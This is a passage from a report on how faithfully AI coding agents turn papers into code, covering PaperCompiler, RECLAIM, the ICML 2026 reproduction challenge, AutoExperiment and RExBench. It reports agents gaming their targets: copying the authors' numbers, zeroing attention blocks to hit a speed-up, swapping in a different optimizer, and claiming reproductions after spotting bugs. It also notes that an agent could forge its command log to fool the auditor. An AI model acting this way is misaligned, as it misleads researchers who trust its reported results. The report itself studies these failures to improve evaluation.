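A list of claims can also guide an agent while it writes code. Liu, Pham and Yoon (2026) argue in *PaperCompiler* that systems that turn papers into code lose requirements. These systems usually condense the paper into a plan and then write the files one at a time. A detail can disappear from the plan, or the model can reinterpret it when it writes a file.

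Their main example is the paper *Universal Neural Functionals*, which builds a network layer from a set of basis elements, one for each valid way of partitioning certain indices. PaperCoder's program had one class to generate the basis and another, connected to it, to build the layer. But the function that should have listed the partitions returned only one, so most of the basis was missing.

PaperCompiler first records where each implementation detail appears in the paper and whether it is stated, left to an outside source, inferred, or unresolved. It copies material such as prompt templates word for word. It then groups the details into requirements, each specifying the behaviour to preserve and the substitutions to forbid. It assigns each core requirement to one file and names the producer and users of every object passed between files. Finally, it writes a contract for each file and generates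 the files in order of dependency, treating the interfaces of finished files as fixed.

iTransformer, a forecasting method, shows why ownership matters. It treats each whole time series as one item and computes attention between series. With seven series of 96 time steps, the attention matrix should be 7 × 7, but an ordinary design that compares time steps would make it 96 × 96. Someone has to transpose the data first, and if the loader and the attention file each leave that to the other, the program may still run. PaperCompiler's contracts assign the transposition to the loader and require the attention file to check for one row and column per series.

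Liu, Pham and Yoon compared PaperCompiler with three other systems on ten papers. A model grader scored each generated repository from 1 to 5, once against the paper alone (reference-free) and once against both the paper and the authors' repository (reference-based). *AutoP2C* (2025) presents a four-stage system that also uses a paper's figures and tables. The system in *AutoReproduce* looks up related papers (three by default) and their code to recover details that the target paper takes for granted.

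| System | Reference-free | Reference-based |
|---|---|---|
| AutoP2C | 2.70 | 2.09 |
| AutoReproduce | 3.38 | 2.65 |
| PaperCoder | 4.45 | 3.83 |
| PaperCompiler | 4.81 | 4.26 |

On a larger set of 90 papers, PaperCompiler's reference-based score was 4.15 and PaperCoder's was 3.65. Both systems used o3-mini, so a better model doesn't explain the half-point difference. Liu, Pham and Yoon call it a 13.8% improvement, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. In the ten-paper comparison, PaperCompiler used about 75% more tokens than PaperCoder.

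They also hand-labelled about 2,600 of the grader's comments on each system. The share of comments about a missing core component fell from 12.3% with PaperCoder to 6.8% with PaperCompiler, and the share rated as high severity fell from 13.2% to 6.1%. Weakened algorithms remained the most common complaint, at 24.6%, down from 28.0%. The share about mismatches between interfaces rose from 2.3% to 4.0%, which is surprising because PaperCompiler is designed to coordinate files.

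PaperCompiler failed to faithfully implement SEABO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from recorded data. Its program switches to a dummy dataset if the user gives no path to the real one, so it can run but be wrong. It also stops with an error in one of the settings the paper requires. The grader identified both problems but still gave the repository about 4.4 out of 5 when comparing it with the authors' code. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a program is faithful, or even that it runs.

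### Why reference-free and reference-based scores disagree

*Paper2Code* introduced both kinds of score. It found that they ranked repositories similarly and concluded that the reference-free score is a reliable proxy when no author code is available.

Reference-free and reference-based graders can disagree because they use different standards. In the earlier example of the missing schedule, a constant learning rate would satisfy a reference-free grader but could lose points with a reference-based one because it lacks the cosine decay that the original code included by accident. But if an agent simplifies a vaguely described method and its repository looks complete, only a comparison with the original code may expose the simplification.

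The scores moved in opposite directions when Liu, Pham and Yoon removed parts of PaperCompiler and regenerated the code for nine papers.

| Version | Reference-free | Reference-based |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.57 | 4.38 |
| Every file gets all the requirements | 4.72 | 4.11 |
| No contracts for individual files | 4.65 | 3.92 |
| No reconciled requirements | 4.44 | 3.86 |

They conclude that the reference-based score is better at detecting lost fidelity. One paper's results support this, since the program written without contracts contained a placeholder instead of a working image-and-text model. But the evidence is thin, with nine papers and one repository for each version, and the full system comes first only on the score they prefer. Similarity to the authors' code also isn't the same as faithfulness to the paper.

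Both findings can be true. The four systems compared differed widely, and both scores ranked them in the same order. Near the top of the scale, the reference-free score has little room to distinguish between versions of a good system.

### Tracing a departure to its source

When a system works from a summary of the paper, a departure from the paper may come from the summary rather than the code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* offers a way to distinguish these two sources, although it covers economics and political science rather than machine learning. Its agents received the data for 48 papers and a model-written summary of the methods, but not the papers or the original code.

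When a reproduced number was off, a model looked for the difference between the agent's code and the authors' code that caused the mismatch. It then checked the links from the authors' code to the paper, from the paper to the summary, and from the summary to the agent's code. A link counts as "contradicts" if both sides cover the point but differ, and as an "omission" if the earlier side specifies something that the later side lacks. Otherwise it counts as "consistent", which includes cases where the agent made its own choice because the summary didn't specify one.

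Suppose the authors' code groups people by neighbourhood when it estimates the uncertainty of a result, and the agent's code doesn't.

| What happened | Code to paper | Paper to summary | Summary to agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper never mentions the grouping | omission | consistent | consistent |
| The summary drops it | consistent | omission | consistent |
| The agent ignores it | consistent | consistent | omission |
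| The agent groups by city instead | consistent | consistent | contradicts |

The final code is the same in the first three rows, but the coding agent made the mistake only in the third. A machine learning study could use the same three links wherever authors have released their code.

The method attributed the largest share of differences to the papers and the second largest to the agents. These shares depend partly on luck. One paper did not explain that its dataset coded Democrats as 200. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200, so the omission caused an error for only one of them.

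Finding a difference was also easier than identifying its source. Human reviewers confirmed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful. Of the source labels for those 49, they confirmed 33, rejected six, and were unsure about ten. On a separate set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to agents and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%. The procedure starts from incorrect numbers, so it never examines errors that barely change the results.

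### Faults that a reader can't see

Some errors can't be seen in the line of code that causes them. Suppose an agent computes a mean-squared error with `((pred - target) ** 2).mean()`, which matches the paper's formula. If `pred` is a column of 32 numbers and `target` is a flat list of 32, the common array libraries subtract every target from every prediction. The program then averages 1,024 squared differences instead of 32, and training pushes all the predictions towards the average target. A reader who checks only this line would mark it correct, but an equivalence test with arrays of those shapes would catch the error.

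Static reading can also raise a false alarm about code that never runs. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which presents a system that gives feedback on draft papers, describes a case where the paper specifies AdamW but a configuration file specifies Adam. The system issues a warning instead of an error because the file may be out of date. Printing the optimizer's name at the start of a short run would show which one the program uses.

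## Matching the paper's reported numbers

Another way to check an agent's code is to run the whole experiment and compare the result with the paper's reported number. This can catch faults that appear only at run time, because they often change the result. A match is good evidence of a faithful implementation only if an unfaithful one would probably not have matched.

### What a match is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a match should change our minds. Let F stand for a faithful program, U for an unfaithful one and M for a result match. Then

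P(F | M) = P(M | F) × P(F) / (P(M | F) × P(F) + P(M | U) × P(U)).

Suppose half of an agent's programs that run are faithful, and 70% of the faithful ones and 10% of the unfaithful ones match the paper's reported numbers. These figures are invented, though the first is close to the rough estimate for ResearchCodeBench. Out of 200 programs, 70 faithful ones and 10 unfaithful ones match, so a matching program has a 70/80, or 87.5%, chance of being faithful. Of the 120 programs that don't match, 30 are faithful, so failing to match lowers the probability from 50% to 25%.

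Now suppose that unfaithful programs match half the time. Then 70 of the 120 matching programs are faithful, or 58%, which is hardly better than the 50% we started with.

The probability that a matching program is faithful also depends on how common faithful programs are. If one program in five is faithful, the probability after a match is only 64% under the first set of figures.

Agents also tend to try again after a miss. Suppose an agent changes the seed or a setting after each miss, for up to five runs, and each run has the same independent chance of matching as before. A faithful program will almost always match within five runs, but an unfaithful one will also match 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so the probability that a matching program is faithful falls from 87.5% to 71%. A reader who sees only the final run can't correct for the earlier attempts.

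Matching more than one number helps. With two independent matches, the first set of figures gives 98%. But two numbers from one program are rarely independent, because a fault that barely affects one may barely affect the other. Numbers that depend on different parts of the code, such as the scores with and without the new method, are a better choice.

### How wrong code can match

Many of the best-documented cases come from *RECLAIM*, a September 2026 benchmark in which Salunkhe and colleagues asked agents to reproduce one number from each of 100 papers. When the target is a single value and the paper states no tolerance, a result within 5% of the target counts as a match.

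The simplest false match is a copied number. The agent knows the target because it has read the paper, and released repositories often contain the authors' results. In nine RECLAIM runs, the agent's main failure was reporting a number that came with the repository. Typically it had run the right experiment, missed the target, and then found a passing number in the authors' files.

Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a wrong loss function lowers a program's accuracy by three points, and test examples that leaked into the training set raise it by three. The program then matches the paper's accuracy despite two semantic errors, and fixing either one would break the match. An agent that adjusts its code until the score agrees with the paper may end up with such a pair of errors.

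Matching a reported number is least informative when the number hardly depends on the method. One paper in RECLAIM introduces LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the normalisation layers of a language model. It reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) A 5% tolerance around 25.76 runs from about 24.5 to 27.0, which includes the 26.73 baseline, so an agent could leave out the method and still match.

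The released code made this mistake easy to make. An option had been renamed to `LNS`, but the program converts the user's choice to lower case before checking it, so `lns` never equals `LNS` and the method never runs. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the fault by comparing the repository with an older copy in the paper's supplement. It fixed the option and checked that the output now differed from the baseline's before starting any GPU training.

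Its model then reached 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without, both within 5% of the target. The run counted as a reproduction, although the improvement the paper is about had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14. Salunkhe and colleagues' grader flagged the smaller gap only as a minor deviation caused by using a single seed. Comparing the size of the improvement would have been a much stricter test.

A percentage tolerance is also too generous near the top of a scale. Another paper reports an average precision of 98.89%, so any score above about 94% would match, even though its shortfall from 100% could be more than five times the paper's. The released training script for this paper never passes on a setting called γ, so γ stays at 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.9. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, noticed and fixed this, and its five runs scored between 98.88% and 98.92%. These scores are far closer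 to the paper's than the tolerance requires, so they are better evidence than a "match" alone.

Speed is especially easy to match with wrong code, because timing a model doesn't check its output. One method for speeding up language models replaces some attention blocks with a simpler linear calculation, and its paper reports a speed-up of 1.20 times. When MiniMax-M2.7's honest version was too slow, the agent made those blocks return zeros, which skips the linear calculation as well and makes the output useless.

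### How faithful code can miss

Chance is one reason a correct program can miss a reported number. MiniMax-M2.7 ran the original pipeline for a reasoning method called SemCoT and got 39% of a set of arithmetic word problems right, where the paper reports about 46%. The original data file has only 200 problems, although the paper mentions 300. If the 200 are a random sample, the measured accuracy of a program whose true accuracy is 46% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The 5% tolerance allows a difference of only 2.3 points, so such a program would miss it about half the time. The agent's shortfall of seven points is about two standard errors, so chance is not the most likely explanation here, but a tolerance this narrow is too strict to separate small faults from chance.

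The random seed used in training adds more variation. Some papers report an average over several seeds, and a single run can easily differ from that average even if the code is correct.

Hardware and software versions also matter. RECLAIM ran on computers with ARM processors, and some Python packages have no ready-made version for ARM, so agents had to rebuild or replace parts of the original software. For one robotics paper, incompatible versions of two simulator libraries silently corrupted the output of the released data converter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash discovered the problem only after training on the corrupted data, and used the rest of its budget working on it.

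Finally, the paper's number may be wrong, or may come from code that does something other than what the paper describes. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used an agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their released code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code, a median of seven per paper. It found the code that produced every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and a further 8.3% trivial. This makes the count more trustworthy than those from most model-written audits, although a discrepancy doesn't necessarily change the paper's headline number.

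Attempts to rerun experiments have had similar results. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the group SAI reviewed all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the conference ICML 2026 and completed 105 reproductions. Only 34 of these confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims, and only eight confirmed more than 80%. The reasons claims went unconfirmed included results that disagreed with the paper, missing files, broken dependencies and public models that had since gone offline. Some failures may also have come from faults in SAI's own attempts, so the figures can't show how many of the papers are wrong. But they suggest that a faithful program could quite often fail to match a paper's reported numbers.

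### RECLAIM's fixed targets

For each paper in RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim, and fixed its result as the target before any agent started. For example, the target for a paper on adapting image-and-text models is a test accuracy of 79.42% on satellite photographs. RECLAIM's evaluation of each paper depends entirely on this one target, whereas PaperBench's Result Match leaves are a small part of its score.

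Of the 100 targets, 62 are single values. For 21 papers the agent only has to beat a stated baseline, and for 14 it has to clear a threshold. These looser targets suit claims such as "our method is better", but many methods other than the paper's could also meet them.

The agent receives the paper's source files, any supplement, links to whatever the authors released, and the target number. It has to work out the experiment's settings from the paper. It gets up to 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor, depending on the experiment. Papers fall into three tiers according to what their authors released.

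| Tier | Papers | Released by the authors | What the agent has to do | Best agent's success rate | All four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 34 | Code, data and trained weights | Run or evaluate the released model | 41% | 23% |
| Retrain | 33 | Code, but no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 27% | 22% |
| Reimplement | 33 | No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% | 10% |

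The four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, and each had one attempt per paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best at the Run tier and tied with Muse Spark 1.2 at Retrain. Muse Spark 1.2 did best at Reimplement, by five papers to four. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these rates don't measure how well the strongest agents of late 2026 perform.

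Only the Reimplement tier tests whether an agent can build a method from its description. At the Run tier, as in CORE-Bench, an agent can match the paper's numbers by loading the authors' weights and running their evaluation, so a match doesn't show whether the agent could have written the code.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 41% at Run to 12% at Reimplement, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Missing code may not fully explain it, because eight of the Reimplement papers need more than 32 GPU-hours, while none of the Run papers do, and scores fell as experiments required more compute. Agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts at the papers that required the most compute.

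Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, and attempts at the papers that needed the most computing used about 6%, so lack of computing time was not the obstacle. Most agents stopped because they thought they had finished or because they had given up on the experiment, much as the early agents in PaperBench did.

The agents differed more in how often they reached at least a partial result than in how often they fully reproduced a paper. At the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 reached at least a partial result on 23 of 33 papers and fully reproduced nine, while MiniMax-M2.7 reached at least a partial result on nine and fully reproduced five. A partial result usually means that the agent ran the right experiment but got the wrong number.

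### Where the attempts went wrong

A language model read the record of each run and assigned the run one main outcome. The table combines the two weakest agents (Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7) into one group and the two strongest (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2) into another, with 200 attempts in each group.

| Main outcome | All 400 attempts | Two weakest agents | Two strongest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
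| Reproduced the target | 72 | 23 | 49 |
| Ran a faithful pipeline but missed the tolerance | 76 | 23 | 53 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or split | 38 | 17 | 21 |
| Stopped before producing any number | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| Could not build the software | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| Never launched the experiment | 13 | 6 | 7 |
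| Reported a number that came with the repository | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| No label | 28 | 12 | 16 |

(The grader confirmed 73 reproductions, but one of them carries the "wrong model" label here.)

Stronger agents had far fewer problems with software and unfinished runs. They were also less than half as likely to rewrite a method without checking it, and somewhat less likely to run the wrong experiment. They were no better at measuring the right model or dataset, launching the experiment at all, or leaving the authors' old numbers alone.

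Agents may keep measuring the wrong thing because the released files can be misleading. For seven papers, a released model's description or configuration file gives a different setting from the one in the paper. When an agent downloads such a model, the program runs without errors and produces a plausible number, and only a comparison with the paper's experimental details reveals the problem.

The 63 unchecked rewrites are RECLAIM's closest equivalent to a count of semantic errors that nobody looked for. In these runs the agent wrote its own version of all or part of the method and never compared any stage with a number it hadn't produced itself. The paper usually supplied a suitable number, most often a baseline in the same table as the target. Of the 63 runs, 38 were at the Reimplement tier, but the other 25 came from papers with released code.

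The run with the poor baseline from the start of this report is one of these. Its baseline scored seven points below the paper's, which is a strong sign of an error in the shared code. The agent kept building on that code, and its version of the full method scored 40.82% against a target of 65.9%.

The agent ran the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%), compared with 160 of the 299 labeled failed runs (54%). When successful agents had to rebuild something, they checked the new part against a number in the paper before starting a large run. Small trial runs were a weaker sign of success. They appeared in 62% of successful runs and 49% of failed runs, as we would expect if trial runs mostly catch crashes.

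An agent can check its implementation carefully and still fail to match a paper's reported numbers. On a paper about training language models more efficiently, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to replace the attention function with a standard one, and the loss became "not a number" because the two functions use opposite conventions for marking which words a model may look at. The agent fixed this and confirmed that the loss agreed with the original function's at training steps 10 and 15. The run still failed because the agent's own time limit stopped the baseline early, which left no fair comparison.

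The labelling model considered the pipeline faithful in 148 runs, of which 72 reproduced the target and 76 missed it. That is a match rate of 49%, a rough check on the 70% invented for the Bayes example. If 49% of faithful programs match and 10% of unfaithful ones still do, a match raises the probability that a program is faithful from 50% to 83%, and a miss lowers it only to 36%.

The 49% could be too high or too low. Some of the 76 runs may contain semantic errors that the labelling model missed, and nobody reproduced the same experiments by hand on the same computers. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore can't separate an agent's mistakes from the effects of seeds and hardware, or from errors in the original paper. But the figure still suggests that a missed target, on its own, is weak evidence that the code is wrong.

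### Tracing each number to its source

A provenance audit lowers the share of unfaithful programs that pass, which makes a match more informative. In RECLAIM, Claude Sonnet 5 does the audit with a fixed rubric. It traces each number to its run, checks the settings, and can recompute scores from saved outputs, but it doesn't rerun the experiment. An audit score of 8 or more out of 10 counts as a reproduction, and a serious violation, such as a number copied from the paper, sets the audit score to zero. Sonnet's verdicts agree fairly well with human graders' verdicts on the same runs.

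The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the audit confirmed 73. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 but had 27 confirmed, so at least eight of the 73 were runs it had not claimed. At most 65 of the 128 claims, or about half, were therefore correct. MiniMax-M2.7 overclaimed the most, with 43 claims and 10 confirmed reproductions.

Some of the false claims came from agents that had found the problem and then explained it away. Qwen3.6-27B had to measure a route-planning method with one option switched off. The paper's script reads the option as text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, so typing `False` switches the option on. The agent noticed that both settings gave the same result, 2.86%, and correctly identified the cause. It then reported the 2.86% as a successful reproduction of the paper's 3.25% for the option switched off, although 2.86% is exactly what the paper reports with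 the option on.

In another case, Muse Spark 1.2 far exceeded the target by using a different optimizer from the one it had to implement. The paper, which came without code, described a new optimizer for compressed networks. The agent's version of the update rule reached only 11.8% accuracy on a ten-class image task after two passes through the data, which is close to guessing. A standard optimizer reached 83%, so the agent used that instead and reported 89.26% against a target of 79.01%. The audit disqualified the run because the agent had in effect trained the baseline that the paper argues against.

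The agent's code for the new optimizer multiplies by the learning rate twice, once when it updates the velocity and again when it updates the weights. With a small learning rate, the weights would hardly move, which may explain the poor accuracy. If so, the agent abandoned the paper's method because of how it interpreted a symbol, and testing the optimizer on a simple function with a known minimum would probably have exposed the mistake.

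An audit can also reject a run whose score matches the paper exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated a released object detector and got 46.3, the same as the paper. The audit marked the run as not reproduced because the target described training the model for 24 epochs, and the agent had only evaluated the released weights. That verdict seems harsh, since the task instructions called for scoring a released model without retraining when its evaluation was the paper's main result. But the audit was right that the score is no evidence about training code the agent never ran.

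RECLAIM's audit relies on files the agent can change, which is its main weakness. The agent has permission to rewrite the log of its own commands, and no check would detect an edit. It could therefore deceive the grader by writing a convincing false log to support a false number. Keeping a second copy of the log where the agent can't reach it would make such edits detectable.

Outsiders usually lack the material to audit a published research agent. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small, and they describe the rates as directional. When a system's code is released without seeds or traces, a reader of a paper it wrote can inspect the program but can't check which run produced the reported number, or how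 many runs came before it.

### A replication with a rule for each target

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (July 2026) describes Paper-replication, a workflow that makes the provenance record part of the agent's work instead of checking it afterwards. Hans and Bilionis tested it on four papers about learning from physical systems. Two use neural networks to solve or discover differential equations, one finds simple equations that describe measured motion, and one estimates physical fields and their uncertainty. Agents replicated each paper three times without access to the original code or the other attempts.

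The agent first lists every computational claim in the paper as a separate target. For each one it has to record how it will judge the result before it looks at the result. The form of the rule depends on the claim:

| Type of target | What the rule compares |
|---|---|
| Numeric, such as a reported error or coefficient | The difference from the paper's number, with a fixed tolerance |
| Distributional, such as a set of random samples | Properties such as the mean, the spread or the number of peaks |
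| Structural, such as which terms appear in an equation | The pattern or relationship that has to appear |
| Visual, where the appearance is itself the claim | The new figure and the original, side by side |

For each output, the agent has to record the run that produced it, the passages of the paper that justify the code, the comparison under the rule, and where the result appears in the final report. Automatic checks reject a numeric target supported only by a similar-looking picture. They also compare digital fingerprints of the agent's figures with those of the paper's figures, which catches direct copies but not all altered ones. Failed and replaced runs stay in the record, so a reader can see how many attempts preceded a match.

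All twelve attempts finished, with all 158 targets matched. The workflow doesn't allow an attempt to finish until every target has matched, so the perfect score adds no information beyond the fact that all twelve finished. They did so with up to ten automatic reminders to continue. Because an agent in this workflow keeps trying until it matches, a match is weaker evidence of a faithful implementation.

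The agent also chooses the targets and the tolerances. Different attempts at the same paper divided it into different numbers of targets and used different kinds of rule for judging a match. Writing the rule down first stops the agent from loosening it after a miss, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start. Hans and Bilionis accept that a passed check is recorded evidence and doesn't prove that the paper allows only the agent's implementation.

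To compare attempts, they set their own threshold for each paper, based on the accuracy it reports. They allowed a 10% error in the coefficients for one of the neural-network papers, although that paper reports errors below 5% on clean data.

The choice of papers probably helped. Three of the four date from 2016 and 2017 and introduced methods that now have many public implementations, so the agent may have memorized much of the code. Bilionis is also an author of the fourth. The study shows that agents with a good record-keeping system can work through well-known papers to the end. Its results can't be compared directly with RECLAIM's 15%, because in RECLAIM somebody else chose the target and the papers were new.

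### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

A public challenge in the summer of 2026 tried the same idea on a far larger scale. Hugging Face, which hosts machine learning models and data, organised it with the research site alphaXiv. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the participating agents, sets the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML conference.

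Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes a challenge that ran from 15 July to 2 August. Participants chose a paper, gave it to a coding agent and published a logbook with the experiments, simplifications and failures for each claim. An automated judge graded the logbooks, and the organisers checked the winning entries themselves.

Hugging Face (2026) told participants to use their own computers only to test the code, then to run the experiment at its real scale and record the command, configuration and GPU type. Participants could use a smaller substitute only if the real experiment was unavailable or not feasible, and they had to label it as a substitute. These records and labels provide much of the information a provenance audit needs.

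Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* is the organisers' account of the results. The 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The organisers had extracted 35,908 claims from these papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, considered 12% (266 papers) fully reproduced, and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because material was missing or the test was too small.

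A paper can fall short because its claims are wrong, because nobody had the computing time, or because the agent made a mistake, so the 12% measures neither the agents' success rate nor the papers' quality. The individual problems found during the challenge are more useful than the 12%. Confirmed cases include a flawed theorem about robustness, an evaluation distorted by padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long), and a paper whose implemented loss function differed from the one in its theory. Authors confirmed several of the findings and began to correct their papers.

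Other apparent discoveries were the agents' own errors. Abid reports that some claimed falsifications turned out on review to be wrong, and that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A commenter who rebuilt the leaderboard for ProCreations, the second-place participant, counted 405 claims that the same automated judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another.

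One of these claims described how a mathematical model behaves for values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. One agent tested four values well below 2/3, at three network sizes. It also saw a failure at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence, and the judge marked the claim as verified. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 itself, at 60 network sizes, and found that the claim failed there. The judge had graded each logbook only on the evidence inside it, and the results in the first logbook appeared to match the claim when read alone.

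## Agents that change existing research code

Matching reported numbers works only for published experiments. People who download a paper's code often want to try something new, such as a different loss term, dataset or model, and they can ask a coding agent to make the change. A faithful implementation then has to make the described change and leave the rest of the method as it was.

An agent that changes existing research code has far fewer choices to make than one that writes a program from scratch, because the repository already loads the data, trains the model and computes the score. But its mistakes are easier to miss, because a working repository runs exactly as before after an edit that does nothing, while a half-written program usually crashes.

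### A loss term that training never uses

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to add a penalty with a weight of 0.1 to an image classifier's loss. The agent finds a function called `total_loss` in `losses.py` and adds the penalty there. But the training script imports a function of the same name from `fast_losses.py`, a copy written to speed up training.

On the first batch, the prediction loss is 0.80 and the penalty is 0.50. The edited function returns

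0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.85,

and the agent's own test confirms this value. Training still uses 0.80. The script runs to the end and prints an accuracy of 71.6%, against 71.2% for the original code, so the agent reports a gain of 0.4 points. In fact the script has trained the same method twice with different random seeds, and the gain is due to chance.

Checking only the edited lines won't reveal the error, because the formula there is correct. An equivalence test on the edited function will also pass. To find the error, a reviewer has to trace the call from the training script or repeat both runs with the same seed. If the code is deterministic, the two runs will then have identical accuracies and identical losses throughout training.

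Other mistakes can spoil the same comparison:

| What the agent did | First loss, baseline run | First loss, new run | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the penalty correctly | 0.80 | 0.85 | The penalty |
| Edited a function that training never calls | 0.80 | 0.80 | Chance |
| Set the weight to 0.1 in the code, but a configuration file resets it to 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Chance |
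| Added the penalty to the baseline as well | 0.85 | 0.85 | Chance |
| Added the penalty, but also halved the batch size | 0.80 | about 0.85 | The penalty and the batch size together |

Printing the loss exposes all of these faults except the changed batch size, which leaves the loss looking about right. The `LNS` option in *RECLAIM* is a real example of a setting that does nothing, because the released code could never switch it on.

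*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, in which a model must repair a complete repository that contains one silent bug. In one example a run leaves an auxiliary loss out of its reported total, and in another an epoch finishes without processing any data. Grading includes a hidden test on the repaired repository, so a good explanation without a working repair fails.

### AutoExperiment: removing more of the code

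*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that varies how much of a paper's original code an agent starts with. It uses the repositories of four papers that other researchers had already replicated. The benchmark masks one to five functions at a time, from a pool of 85, and the agent has to rewrite them, run the experiments and report the results. The agent gets the paper without its numerical results, and the commands that run the experiments. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces with the same commands.

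The table shows the pass rates for one and two masked functions. The last column is the square of the one-function rate, the rate we would expect for two functions if the errors were independent.

| Model | One function | Two functions | Two, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
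| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models almost never passed. Kim and colleagues call the drop precipitous, but most of the drop from one missing function to two is what we would expect from multiplying the chances of getting each function right. The rest could come from the fixed budget (50 steps, 30 minutes and one dollar per attempt) or from the larger number of experiments that have to match.

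The mix of papers also changes as more functions are removed. One paper supplies 33 of the 85 functions, and so 39% of the tasks with one function missing. Because the number of possible combinations grows quickly, it supplies 86% of the possible tasks with five missing. If Kim and colleagues sampled evenly from all the combinations, the results for five functions mostly reflect one repository, and the curve would be steeper or flatter depending on how hard that repository is.

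Surprisingly, access to the paper barely helped GPT-4o when one function was missing. It passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. Kim and colleagues found that other functions in the repository often showed what the missing one should do, and that agents tended to imitate the code around the gap. Memorized code from the public repositories may also have helped. Searching the full paper also added little in SciReplicate-Bench, which masks single functions. When four functions were missing in Kim and colleagues' tasks, however, agents without the paper never passed.

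GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3% with one attempt to 48.2% when a success in any of five attempts counted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 31.8% to 42.2%. If GPT-4o's attempts had been independent, five of them would have solved 89% of the tasks, so it evidently kept failing on the same functions. Achieving the five-attempt rates in practice would also require someone to pick out the correct attempt, which here requires the authors' results. When the models chose among their own attempts, their pass rates rose by only part of the difference between the one-attempt and five-attempt rates.

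Kim and colleagues also compared agents to a fixed pipeline that retrieves relevant text and code, writes the function once and runs the experiment. GPT-4o scored 8.3% in the pipeline and 35.3% as an agent. o3-mini scored 27.8% and 33.3%, which is consistent with a difference of two tasks in a sample of only 36.

Debugging probably explains part of the agents' advantage, since 69.4% of their first attempts crashed. Agents got the code running again in 29.1% of runs, and 18.6% of runs ended with correct code. If all the correct runs were among the repaired ones, 36% of the repaired programs ran but were wrong.

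AutoExperiment can't measure the fault in the loss example. Kim and colleagues masked only functions that the experiment crashes without, so training certainly calls them, and the agent is given the exact place to write each one.

### RExBench: changes that nobody has published

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to find where in the code to make changes. The benchmark has 12 tasks, each extending published research, mostly on language models. One task builds on WinoDict, a test of whether a language model can learn a made-up word from its definition. The agent has to replace the made-up words with existing English words, both common and rare, inflect them to fit each sentence, and then rerun the experiment.

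For each extension, an expert with at least PhD-student experience first checked that the original code reproduced the paper's results. The expert then implemented the extension, recorded the outcome and wrote instructions for the agent, and at least one other author validated the work. The instructions describe the experiment but leave the agent to plan the edits. The WinoDict instructions also require the agent to leave the rest of the repository unchanged.

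Edwards and colleagues apply the agent's edits to a fresh copy of the repository and run it on the same hardware as the expert's version. If the experiment is deterministic, the results must match the expert's exactly. Otherwise, they must fall within two standard deviations of the average of five expert runs. If results varied freely and followed a normal distribution, a range based on only five runs would exclude about one in seven correct programs. But Edwards and colleagues fix the random seeds wherever they can, and they found no correct programs outside the range or incorrect ones inside it.

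This is a stronger test than matching a number from a paper. The agent never sees the target score, so it can't copy that score or adjust the code until the result matches. The experts' solutions have stayed in private storage, which makes contamination unlikely.

Each agent made five attempts at each of the 12 tasks. The table gives counts out of 60, calculated from the published rates, for five models in the OpenHands scaffold.

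| Model | Ran | Right result | Ran but wrong | Wrong, as a share of running code | Ran, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42 | 25 | 17 | 40% | 49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41 | 20 | 21 | 51% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 37 | 16 | 21 | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 22 | 5 | 17 | 77% | 31% |
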